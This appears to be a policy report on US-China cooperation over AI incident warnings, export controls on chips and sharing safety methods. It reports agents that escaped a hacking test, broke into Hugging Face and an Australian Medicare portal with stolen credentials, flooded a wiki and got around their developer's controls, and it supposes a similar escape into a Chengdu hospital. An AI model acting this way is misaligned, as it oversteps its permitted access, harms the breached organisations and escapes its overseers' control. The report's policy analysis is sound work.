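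Asia Society thinks the order may also have led companies and governments outside both countries to consider Chinese open-source models, which Washington can't withdraw from them. Using these models would make accidents harder to report. Anthropic has the logs when an agent runs on its servers, but a customer who downloads a model and runs it privately may be the only one who knows that something has gone wrong.

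### The chips China may buy

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, relaxed its policy on sales of some AI chips to China. It had normally refused licences for these sales, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers applications case by case. The change applies to chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but not the company's best.

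BIS (2026) sets demanding conditions for exporting the chips to China. Making them must not take factory capacity away from similar or better products for American customers. The buyer needs adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to check the chip's performance. Buyers in China must also vet their own customers and prevent barred users from reaching the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Loveless' *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* highlights that the US government takes a 25% cut.

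In November Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne. He said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind.

### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to customers in China.

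BIS filed a rule targeting remote access to GPUs on 16 November and published it three days later with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also applies if the data centre's customers are based in Macau or in other countries under an American arms embargo, or have an ultimate parent based there.

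The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly the number of calculations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore roughly 760 H100s, close to the 750 chips reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a limit of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which would imply a score of about 36,000 each.

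A company can't avoid the limit by dividing its work among linked data centres or renting through a middleman. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for such customers. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. It exempts systems that recommend products to online shoppers.

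According to National Law Review, BIS also now takes the position that renting out this computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although its rules had not expressly said so. WilmerHale thinks the new rule appears to exceed the agency's powers, since BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. After seeing BIS reinterpret a three-year-old rule, a company will want written assurance before it explains a safeguard to a Chinese laboratory.

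### Why a Chinese company might hide an accident

The chip rule doesn't stop anyone from sending a warning, but it could make a Chinese company less willing to provide evidence. Suppose the Hangzhou laboratory's agent got into the hospital in Ohio while running on American chips in Malaysia. If the laboratory exceeded the computing limit and the data centre had no licence, the logs used to prove that the intrusion was an accident would also help to prove a breach of American export rules. The data centre's owner could lose access to new chips, so it would also want to stay quiet.

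A minimal alert could omit where the agent ran, but American investigators would soon ask, because they would need to know which machines to disconnect. The US government could promise not to use incident reports to enforce its chip rules, though members of Congress who think enforcement is already too weak would probably object.

The same rule might also help investigators identify the owner of an unreported agent. Suppliers are supposed to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers. These records would be less useful if the owner were a small customer, and a few agents can probably cause serious trouble with far fewer than 750 chips.

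### The argument over linkage

Beijing condemned the rule on 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met. The commerce ministry said the rule went against the "important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also asked for consultation. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of unjustifiably holding back China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

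Some Chinese scholars put more emphasis on American politics in explaining the US rule on AI chips. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University called the rule hasty and blamed domestic pressure and struggles between government departments. Lawyers at the American firm WilmerHale also saw signs that the government was split over whether to issue it.

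MacCarthy and Schonander, like McGuire, want to keep these disputes out of the safety talks. They point out that Americans who favour tougher controls can still support cooperation on safety. They also rule out offering China better chips in return for restrictions on its open-source models. McGuire argues that even tougher controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

This arrangement suits Washington better than Beijing, because Washington could tighten the controls at any time without having to defend them in the safety talks, while China would be expected to keep discussing its own models. Chinese officials have good reason to think the controls are negotiable, because they have negotiated over them before. In November 2025, after trade talks with China, BIS began a one-year suspension of a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by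 firms already on its lists (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

The June order also makes it harder to keep safety talks separate from export controls, because Washington used an export control to deal with a safety risk. If Bessent's specialists explain how the United States tests models before release, their Chinese counterparts will ask what happens when officials decide that a released model is too risky, and an honest answer would have to mention export controls.

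Export controls and AI safety are also handled by some of the same officials, which makes it harder to keep the two agendas separate. BIS (2026) announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent, who leads the safety talks for Washington, therefore heads a department that wrote the chip rule. China's commerce ministry, which threatened countermeasures, also treats the AI Dialogue as part of its trade consultations.

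Keeping the dispute over chip controls out of the talks still makes sense for incident alerts, because a country whose hospital is under attack shouldn't have to settle a trade dispute before it can get help. That separation is harder to defend for the exchange of safety methods, which is slower and more valuable to the recipient. Chinese officials may reasonably ask why they should tell the United States how their strongest models fail while it is trying to stop them from building stronger ones.

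### What happened in Shenzhen

Before the leaders met, The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might sour the AI talks. In public, at least, the leaders kept the dispute separate from the talks. Beijing's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety and didn't mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was not surprised, because Beijing was concentrating on the broader direction of relations. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

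Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned earlier that month amid allegations, which China rejects, that a businesswoman close to him was working for Chinese intelligence, but Bessent said the matter did not come up when Trump met Xi.

The hour-long meeting was an easy test of separation because both leaders wanted it to succeed. Xi was hosting a regional summit, and Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed a harder test, whether the leaders' agreements turn into working arrangements that don't need a president to settle every dispute. The November session of the AI Dialogue would have been a good test case, but neither government seems to have announced a result. If the session didn't take place, the reason may have been unrelated to the chip rule.

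The dispute could resume early in 2027. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have until mid-February to get their licences. If Beijing retaliates then, the people setting up the incident channel may have to do so during a new dispute over chips.

### If Fable 5 had escaped in June

Suppose the agents in the Chengdu hospital had been running on Fable 5 and had escaped from a test on 13 June, the day after the order. Anthropic could lawfully have told the hospital to disconnect its machines. Sharing Anthropic's logs would have been less straightforward, because they would contain the model's output. Anthropic's lawyers would have had to decide whether sending that output to China gave a foreigner access to a restricted model. It probably didn't, but few of them would have wanted to risk it without asking the Commerce Department.

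The 13th was a Saturday, so how quickly the evidence could have been shared would have depended on whether anyone at Commerce could answer that weekend. Waiting for the government to lift the order would have taken almost three weeks. Anthropic would also have had trouble finding the right person to contact in Beijing, because the two governments had agreed in May to hold talks but not yet to set up an incident channel.

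Washington had just restricted Fable 5 as dangerous, so Chinese officials would have had little reason to doubt that it was. They might have found it harder to believe that the escape was an accident. The United States was cutting foreigners off from its strongest models, and someone in Beijing would surely have suggested that it was reserving those models for attacks.

The plan for official AI talks survived the June order, which came 24 days after Beijing announced the talks. In September the two governments also agreed to set up the incident channel. It is too early to know whether both plans will survive the November rule.

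## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and whether a rival would have been told

Six days after Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5, an AI agent from another American company, OpenAI, broke into an Australian government health portal. The government of Australia, a close American ally, heard nothing about it for 84 days. In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. China had no part in either incident, but the Australian case shows that a warning can be slow even when no rivalry delays it.

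### Nine days in July

The agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe. By OpenAI's account, its staff first saw a possible connection on 20 July, a day after an internal alarm had led them to their own agents. The staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had left on a third company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

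OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection within a day of comparing what they had found. A Chinese platform in Hugging Face's place might have had the same server address in its records but nobody at OpenAI to ask about it. Its investigators could easily have concluded that the Americans were attacking them on purpose.

Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were getting unauthorised internet access. On 27 June an alarm led staff to one of the tests, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how much the May finding mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that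 the company missed or failed to act on. A rule that requires a company to report what it "knows" therefore has to specify whose knowledge counts.

It is unclear when the US government found out. On 23 July a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. The official spoke two days after OpenAI's announcement, so Kratsios may have learned about the incident when the public did. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported the same day that the FBI would not comment.

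The detailed accounts came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. OpenAI published 37 pages, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published 91. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about new evidence that the agents' activity was "more sprawling and significant" than the company had disclosed. He was also troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing.

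### Eighty-four days to Canberra

The agent that broke into the Australian portal was doing ordinary research on medical spending. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), it got past the controls on a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

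OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that Altman and Marles did not discuss the breach when they met in person on 1 September. We don't know whether anyone had told Altman about it by then.

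OpenAI finally emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. Canberra time on 10 September. OpenAI's lawyers and security staff had drafted the message partly with AI, and they sent it to an address for security tips from the public that agency staff checked once a day. The agency's security team opened it the following afternoon, started checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. That same day, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear until nine days after the email.

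| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI connects the break-in to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| A senior official hears | By 23 July | About 19 September |
| The public hears | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 23 September |

OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the Medicare breach and another 29 to report it. The Australian government then took nine days to inform its most senior leaders. A hotline between Washington and Canberra could have shortened only those last nine days, unless OpenAI had told Washington first.

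Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the 29-day delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Kwon called the response "not good enough", and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

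Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no notification "at all" before 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). It is quite possible that nobody in Washington knew earlier, but if anyone did, they did not tell an ally with which the United States shares intelligence every day. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* relays newspaper reports that OpenAI's models also affected websites of the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Commerce houses CAISI, yet its own website was apparently among those OpenAI identified in its later review.

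It is unclear whether OpenAI would have told a Chinese ministry. The company had several reasons to repair relations with Australia, where it has customers and where a parliament could embarrass it. It does not offer its products in China, and an email from its lawyers to Beijing would raise the same questions about export controls and Chinese suspicion as earlier cases did. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but it generally withholds their names, so outsiders can't tell whether any are Chinese.

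### Who has to report an escaped agent

Paul Triolo's first condition for an incident channel was that each country require its big AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing reporting requirements have large gaps.

In the United States, a company that loses control of an AI agent has no general federal duty to report it, because the June order is voluntary and the AI Incident Reporting Act is still a bill. A 2022 federal law provides for critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the duty falls on the victim. A hospital might therefore have to report a break-in before the company whose agents were responsible had to say anything.

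The most relevant American reporting duty is in a state law, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) cited this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI when it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May.

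California's definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The Medicare breach would almost certainly not qualify. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face case qualifies, since the agents got around OpenAI's controls but hurt nobody. California may pass reports to the federal government but doesn't have to, so even a report filed on time might not reach federal officials.

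The EU's code sets shorter deadlines, including five days for serious cyber security breaches involving a model, but it does not clearly cover everything that agents do. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own material, an incident that was neither a security breach nor a serious harm under the code's categories. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks and said nothing.

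OpenAI had drawn a similar distinction. According to SiliconANGLE, it treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. It treated the wiki as another instance of "misalignment", meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, which it had already described in its research. But the company later concluded that misalignment had driven the Hugging Face attack too. It then said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. If Washington and Beijing agree to report only "security incidents", a company could in good faith classify a serious escape as misalignment and not report it.

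China's general reporting duties are stricter. Under rules in force since November 2025, most network operators must report a relatively serious incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one hour. However, the rules mainly cover harm to the operator's own networks and data. If a Hangzhou laboratory's AI agent broke into a hospital's network in Ohio, the laboratory's own network might be unharmed, and its lawyers could reasonably doubt whether the four-hour clock had started. The Chinese government has other ways to make a laboratory disclose information, but officials would first have to know what to ask about.

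No Australian rule required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach sooner. The Australian government is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. American and Chinese negotiators can start talking before their own countries' laws are perfect. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a realistic first goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. They could begin with the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI has already published so much about it. They would only need to ask which official in each country would have had to be told, and when.

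### Why a racing government might keep quiet

Suppose these laws worked and Washington learned of an escape within the hour. It would still have to decide whether to tell Beijing.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman examine the related problem of why rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though both could save money. They blame a trade-off in monitoring. A government must be open enough for its rival to see that it is keeping the bargain, but the rival may also learn where to strike. A deal is possible only if some level of openness reassures one side without endangering the other, and often no such level exists.

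Iraq is one of their cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons. To prove it had none, the Iraqi government would have had to open its most sensitive sites, including those used by the people who protected Saddam Hussein. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those people, so Saddam had some reason to fear openness, though his government also had plenty to hide.

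Washington could be in a similar position with an AI company's logs. The pages that best proved an escape was accidental would also show Chinese intelligence officers how to get past the safeguards that failed. But Coe and Vaynman were writing about monitoring that lasts for years, and a single alert requires far less openness. The sender chooses what to put in it and doesn't have to let anyone into the building. Their argument therefore applies much better to sharing evidence than to sending a request to disconnect some machines.

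A second theory suggests that openness between rivals can be dangerous even when nobody uses it to plan an attack. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of care *s* between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

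When two teams know each other's ability, the leader chooses a level of care, *s*, equal to its lead divided by *e*, which measures how much the teams mind losing. The maximum level of care is 1. If the leader took more care than its lead allows, the other team would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, *s* is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams mind losing half as much (*e* = 0.5), *s* doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

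Teams that know less can be safer. When they know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. According to the equations, two such teams both take full care when *e* = 1 and abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If the same teams know all the abilities, some find that the race is close, and the average risk of disaster rises to about 42%.

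This simple model assumes that there is one winner and one possible disaster, that every team already knows how much a given level of care reduces the risk, and that there are no small accidents to learn from. Real developers do have small accidents, and hearing about someone else's may change their minds about the danger. The model therefore supports caution about telling a rival how far ahead or behind it is, but gives much less reason to hide an escape.

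### Accident notices and progress reports

A rival can learn from a progress report how well an unreleased model scores or when the next one will be ready, but from an accident notice it mostly learns how careful the developer was. If Chinese engineers learn that a common kind of test environment failed to contain an agent, they can check their own, and they gain little that would help them build a stronger model. They might even decide that racing is riskier than they had thought.

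The two can overlap, as OpenAI's account of 26 August shows. The company wrote that a highly capable model it had never meant to release was behind most of the attack, and that it had delayed its frontier training runs afterwards. A Chinese competitor could infer from the model's role that OpenAI's private models were better at hacking than the ones it sold, and from the delay that OpenAI's lead might be about to shrink. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader takes less care when it learns that its lead is shrinking.

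The email to Services Australia revealed much less. In five paragraphs, OpenAI's security team described what "an OpenAI model" had reached and the flaw it had used, said what they had found no evidence of, and offered a briefing. They didn't mention the model's test scores or OpenAI's training plans. The Australian government complained about when the email came and where OpenAI sent it. If sent earlier, the same text would have been a reasonable first notice to a Chinese ministry.

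### A worked example

The choice between warning and silence can be written as a simple rule, with numbers that are only an illustration and do not describe any real case. A government that learns its country's agents have escaped into a rival's networks should warn the rival if

*qV* + *rP* > *K*

- *q* is the chance that the warning prevents harm.
- *V* is the harm to itself that the government would avoid.
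- *r* is the chance that the rival would find out about its silence.
- *P* is the penalty for having concealed the escape.
- *K* is the cost of disclosure, such as embarrassment and lost secrets.

Let *q* = 0.3, *V* = 40, *r* = 0.5 and *P* = 20. The warning then avoids 0.3 × 40 = 12 in harm and 0.5 × 20 = 10 in penalties, so it is worth 22 altogether. The government stays silent if the loss from disclosure, *K*, is 30, but sends the warning if *K* is 15. Negotiators can therefore change the decision by lowering *K*, for example by agreeing on a warning format that leaves out technical details.

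The result also depends heavily on *r*, the chance of discovery. A government that expects the rival to find out anyway has much more reason to speak first. With *K* = 15, the government warns only if *r* is above 0.15. If *r* is 0.1, the left side is 14, and even the disclosure with the lower *K* isn't worth making.

OpenAI's conduct fits this pattern, although it is a company and may not have reasoned this way. Hugging Face was already investigating and had the address of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI was unlikely to stay hidden. It told Hugging Face on the day it saw the connection. Services Australia had not noticed the Medicare breach, and OpenAI took 29 days to tell it. But that breach was also less serious, and OpenAI's staff found it in a review of billions of agent runs, so the delay may have been due more to workload than to calculation.

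*V* counts only harm to the government that sends the warning. Harm to patients in a Chinese hospital counts only if it leads to harm to the United States, for instance because Beijing mistakes the accident for an attack and retaliates. A government that cares about the patients for their own sake can add them to *V*, and most officials would probably want to. As it stands, the formula fairly describes how a rival indifferent to the patients would behave, and a channel ought to work even for such a rival.

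### False alarms, delay and blame

The rule assumes that the government knows the escape is real. OpenAI's on-call staff were not certain in June, and a company that reported every strange alarm would soon be ignored. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is genuine. The government still loses *K* if it reports a false alarm, but the report prevents no harm and silence would not have been punished as concealment, so the condition becomes *p*(*qV* + *rP*) > *K*. With the numbers above and *K* = 15, the government has to be at least 68% sure before it sends anything.

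This makes Kwon's explanation easier to understand. Waiting for more facts raises *p*, and a company that waits feels responsible rather than secretive. But *q* falls in the meantime, because the agents may finish what they are doing. By 10 September the Medicare agent had been gone for twelve weeks, and the email could only help Services Australia close the hole. Marking the first message "unconfirmed" would make a mistake less damaging, so a company could send a warning earlier.

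The formula also includes blame only for silence. OpenAI's late admission brought it public anger, a parliamentary hearing and a government review of whether the breach broke Australian law. Some of this was for the delay, but a prompt email would have done little to prevent the rest. If a rival would blame a government as severely for disclosing an incident as for being caught hiding one, *P* is no longer a reason to warn. American officials would have to believe that Beijing would treat an honest report more leniently, and they have little experience to support that belief.

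The company and its government also weigh the decision differently. A break-in at a Chinese hospital might lead to a crisis between two nuclear powers, which would count for much more in Washington's *V* than in the company's. The company's *K* includes lawsuits and lost customers, which the government's does not. So a company may sensibly keep quiet about an accident that its government would want to report. A legal duty to report, with fines for hiding an incident, raises the company's *P* and makes its decision more likely to match the government's.

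Nobody can estimate these numbers during an emergency, so the calculation is more useful for deciding beforehand which alarms always go to the other country.

### The five questions for the two incidents

No secrecy law seems to have delayed OpenAI's email to Canberra, and Kwon gave the inquiry no legal reason why it was late. A similar email to a Chinese agency would probably also have been lawful, because American export rules have an exception for repairing flaws.

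Neither warning came in time. OpenAI told Hugging Face a week after the intrusion ended, and by then Hugging Face had replaced some of the stolen credentials on its own. The Medicare warning came even later. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and give them regular updates.

Hugging Face answered on the day OpenAI called. Services Australia wanted the information but took almost 36 hours to open the email, because OpenAI had sent it to a mailbox for members of the public rather than to the agency's round-the-clock security centre. The emergency contacts that Xiao Qian proposed for Washington and Beijing would avoid this mistake if both sides tested them every month.

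Both recipients could check the central claim without trusting OpenAI. Hugging Face compared credentials, and Services Australia's technicians confirmed the flaw on their own server. It is harder to check whether the breach was deliberate. Australian ministers treated it as an accident, but a Chinese official would notice that OpenAI had chosen which seven days the outside researchers could examine at Hugging Face.

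No political break tested either exchange. According to the documents released in November, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, even though relations were friendly. American and Chinese officials would need to agree beforehand on who may publish a warning and when. Otherwise, the first warning they exchange could start a dispute that closes the channel.

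## Proposals for sharing warnings and safety methods without giving secrets away

Before the next accident, American and Chinese officials could agree on a warning message as plain as OpenAI's email to Canberra, so that nobody has to draft one in a hurry. Sharing evidence and safety methods requires more complex arrangements, some of which exist only in research papers.

### An agreed notice

Neither government has published a form for AI incidents. This invented one shows what the Americans might send in the Chengdu case.

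| Field | Sample entry | What the sender leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Agents entered about 02:40 UTC, company noticed at 05:15 | How anyone found out |
| Type of system | AI agent that can run commands and use passwords | The model's name and test scores |
| Affected networks | One hospital in Chengdu, 14 machine addresses attached | The agents' route out of the test environment |
| Still active? | Yes | Which safeguards failed |
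| Confidence | Unconfirmed | The analysis behind this judgement |
| Help wanted | Check and disconnect the listed machines, keep their records | The company's own logs |
| Contact | Telephone number of a 24-hour desk, message number | Names of engineers |
| Next update | By 12:00 UTC | Nothing |

The company would supply the facts, an American duty officer would send the form, and a duty officer in Beijing would pass it to the hospital, much as the nuclear centres handle launch notices. The form has no box for intent, because every sender would say the incident was an accident. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that neither side trusts the other to judge "intent", a word their 2015 promise about commercial hacking depended on.

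The duty officer also needs a rule for when to send the form. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria that sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that deserve an alert and those that other countries can ignore. Some events, such as a developer losing control of its system or a model's weights leaking, need coordination even if nobody has been hurt yet. This idea comes from World Health Organization rules that require countries to report any case of smallpox. Under these criteria, the American company would report the Chengdu escape before the hospital's computers went down.

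Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents and found that they worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause. The criteria excluded a case of military targeting because they follow existing rules, which often exclude military AI. If American and Chinese negotiators copied that exclusion, their form would miss some of the accidents that most resemble an attack.

The duty officer also depends on companies for the facts. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in both countries do not currently provide what a channel would need. The Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for the government to receive incident reports, but it is not a regulator.

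### Clearing the answers in advance

The duty officer can send the form quickly only if everyone with a say over its contents has approved them beforehand. They could do this field by field, for example by approving six descriptions of the type of system, from which the officer would pick one. The NSA would approve the fields that touch on intelligence, the Commerce Department those that touch on export controls, and the big AI companies those that touch on trade secrets. In Beijing, the secrecy authorities and the ministries would do the same, which would also protect a junior officer who is afraid to reply. Someone senior would still have to read any free text, so the form should have very little of it.

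If an officer could answer a question with "withheld", the other side would learn that there was a secret. A single answer meaning "unknown or not available" avoids this, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest sender to hide what it knows.

Sometimes the important fact will come from a secret report. American intelligence agencies often write a less secret version of these reports below a "tearline", named for the place where people once tore the paper. Suppose an NSA report describes an intercept in Sichuan at 03:10 that showed AI agents copying files between two hospital servers. The sanitised version might say only that agents built on an American model may be active on two servers at the hospital.

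That may still reveal too much. If only someone watching the hospital's network could know which two servers were involved, Chinese investigators would work out that the NSA was watching. The analyst could name the hospital without naming the servers, or wait until the company's logs showed the same thing. The hospital would then get a vaguer or later warning, and the NSA would normally have to approve it either way.

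### Thin, false and revealing notices

A notice as short as the sample may give too little detail to act on. The hospital's technicians could check 14 machines and disconnect them, but they wouldn't know how to repair the flaw or whether the agents had left anything behind. The company would have to send those details in later updates, once it had found them and its lawyers had cleared them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that companies and governments exchange such lessons, including those from near misses, perhaps through an information sharing centre like those in other industries. It ranks this work second in importance on its agenda. A centre for American companies would help Chengdu only if it published its findings or had permission to send them to China.

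A false notice could do direct damage. If Chinese operators got used to disconnecting machines on American advice, an attacker could send a notice listing the servers that run a power station, and the operators might shut them down. Recipients should therefore investigate first and disconnect a machine only if they find signs of an intruder. They should refuse any notice that asks them to install software. These precautions take some time, and they don't stop a government from reporting a deliberate attack as an accident.

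Such suspicions would be hard to avoid. On 8 September 2026, the NSA and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Less than two weeks later, Bessent told reporters about the proposed alert system. Officials in Beijing who read that accusation are unlikely to accept an American notice without verifying it.

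Notices can also reveal weak points, especially when the country under attack asks for help. If Beijing asked whether American agents were inside its power grid, it would tell Washington that someone had got in and that China could detect the intrusion. It could reveal less by listing only the outside addresses the agents were using. American companies could compare these with their own servers' addresses without learning which Chinese machines the agents had reached. China would still reveal that it had detected the traffic.

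### What technical bodies could share

Safety methods need a slower exchange, for example between CAISI and Chinese testing institutes. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, compares the risks of cooperating on four subjects. The risks are that cooperation could speed up AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues base their ratings on argument, not on measurements.

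| Subject | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Ways to verify claims | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

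Written procedures are the safest because they mostly record what both sides already know. They include standards for AI incidents, which would have to define an incident and specify who should receive what information. Ways to verify claims are also fairly safe because the two sides can limit a check to facts they have agreed to disclose. But a partner might hide a flaw in a jointly built tool in order to cheat later. To reduce this risk, Bucknall and colleagues suggest building such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

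Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their techniques can make it more useful. Asking models to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved their results on many tasks. According to the paper, evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model is less risky. Ding's study of nuclear safety suggests more caution about monitors that engineers have to adapt to a particular model.

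In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for topics on which the United States and China already agree. They collected 430 quotations from 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, and graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. Topics with strong or moderate overlap included unreliable systems, the need for transparency, the involvement of many different groups and the use of AI to improve safety. A longer version, Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, leaves out topics that are too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes.

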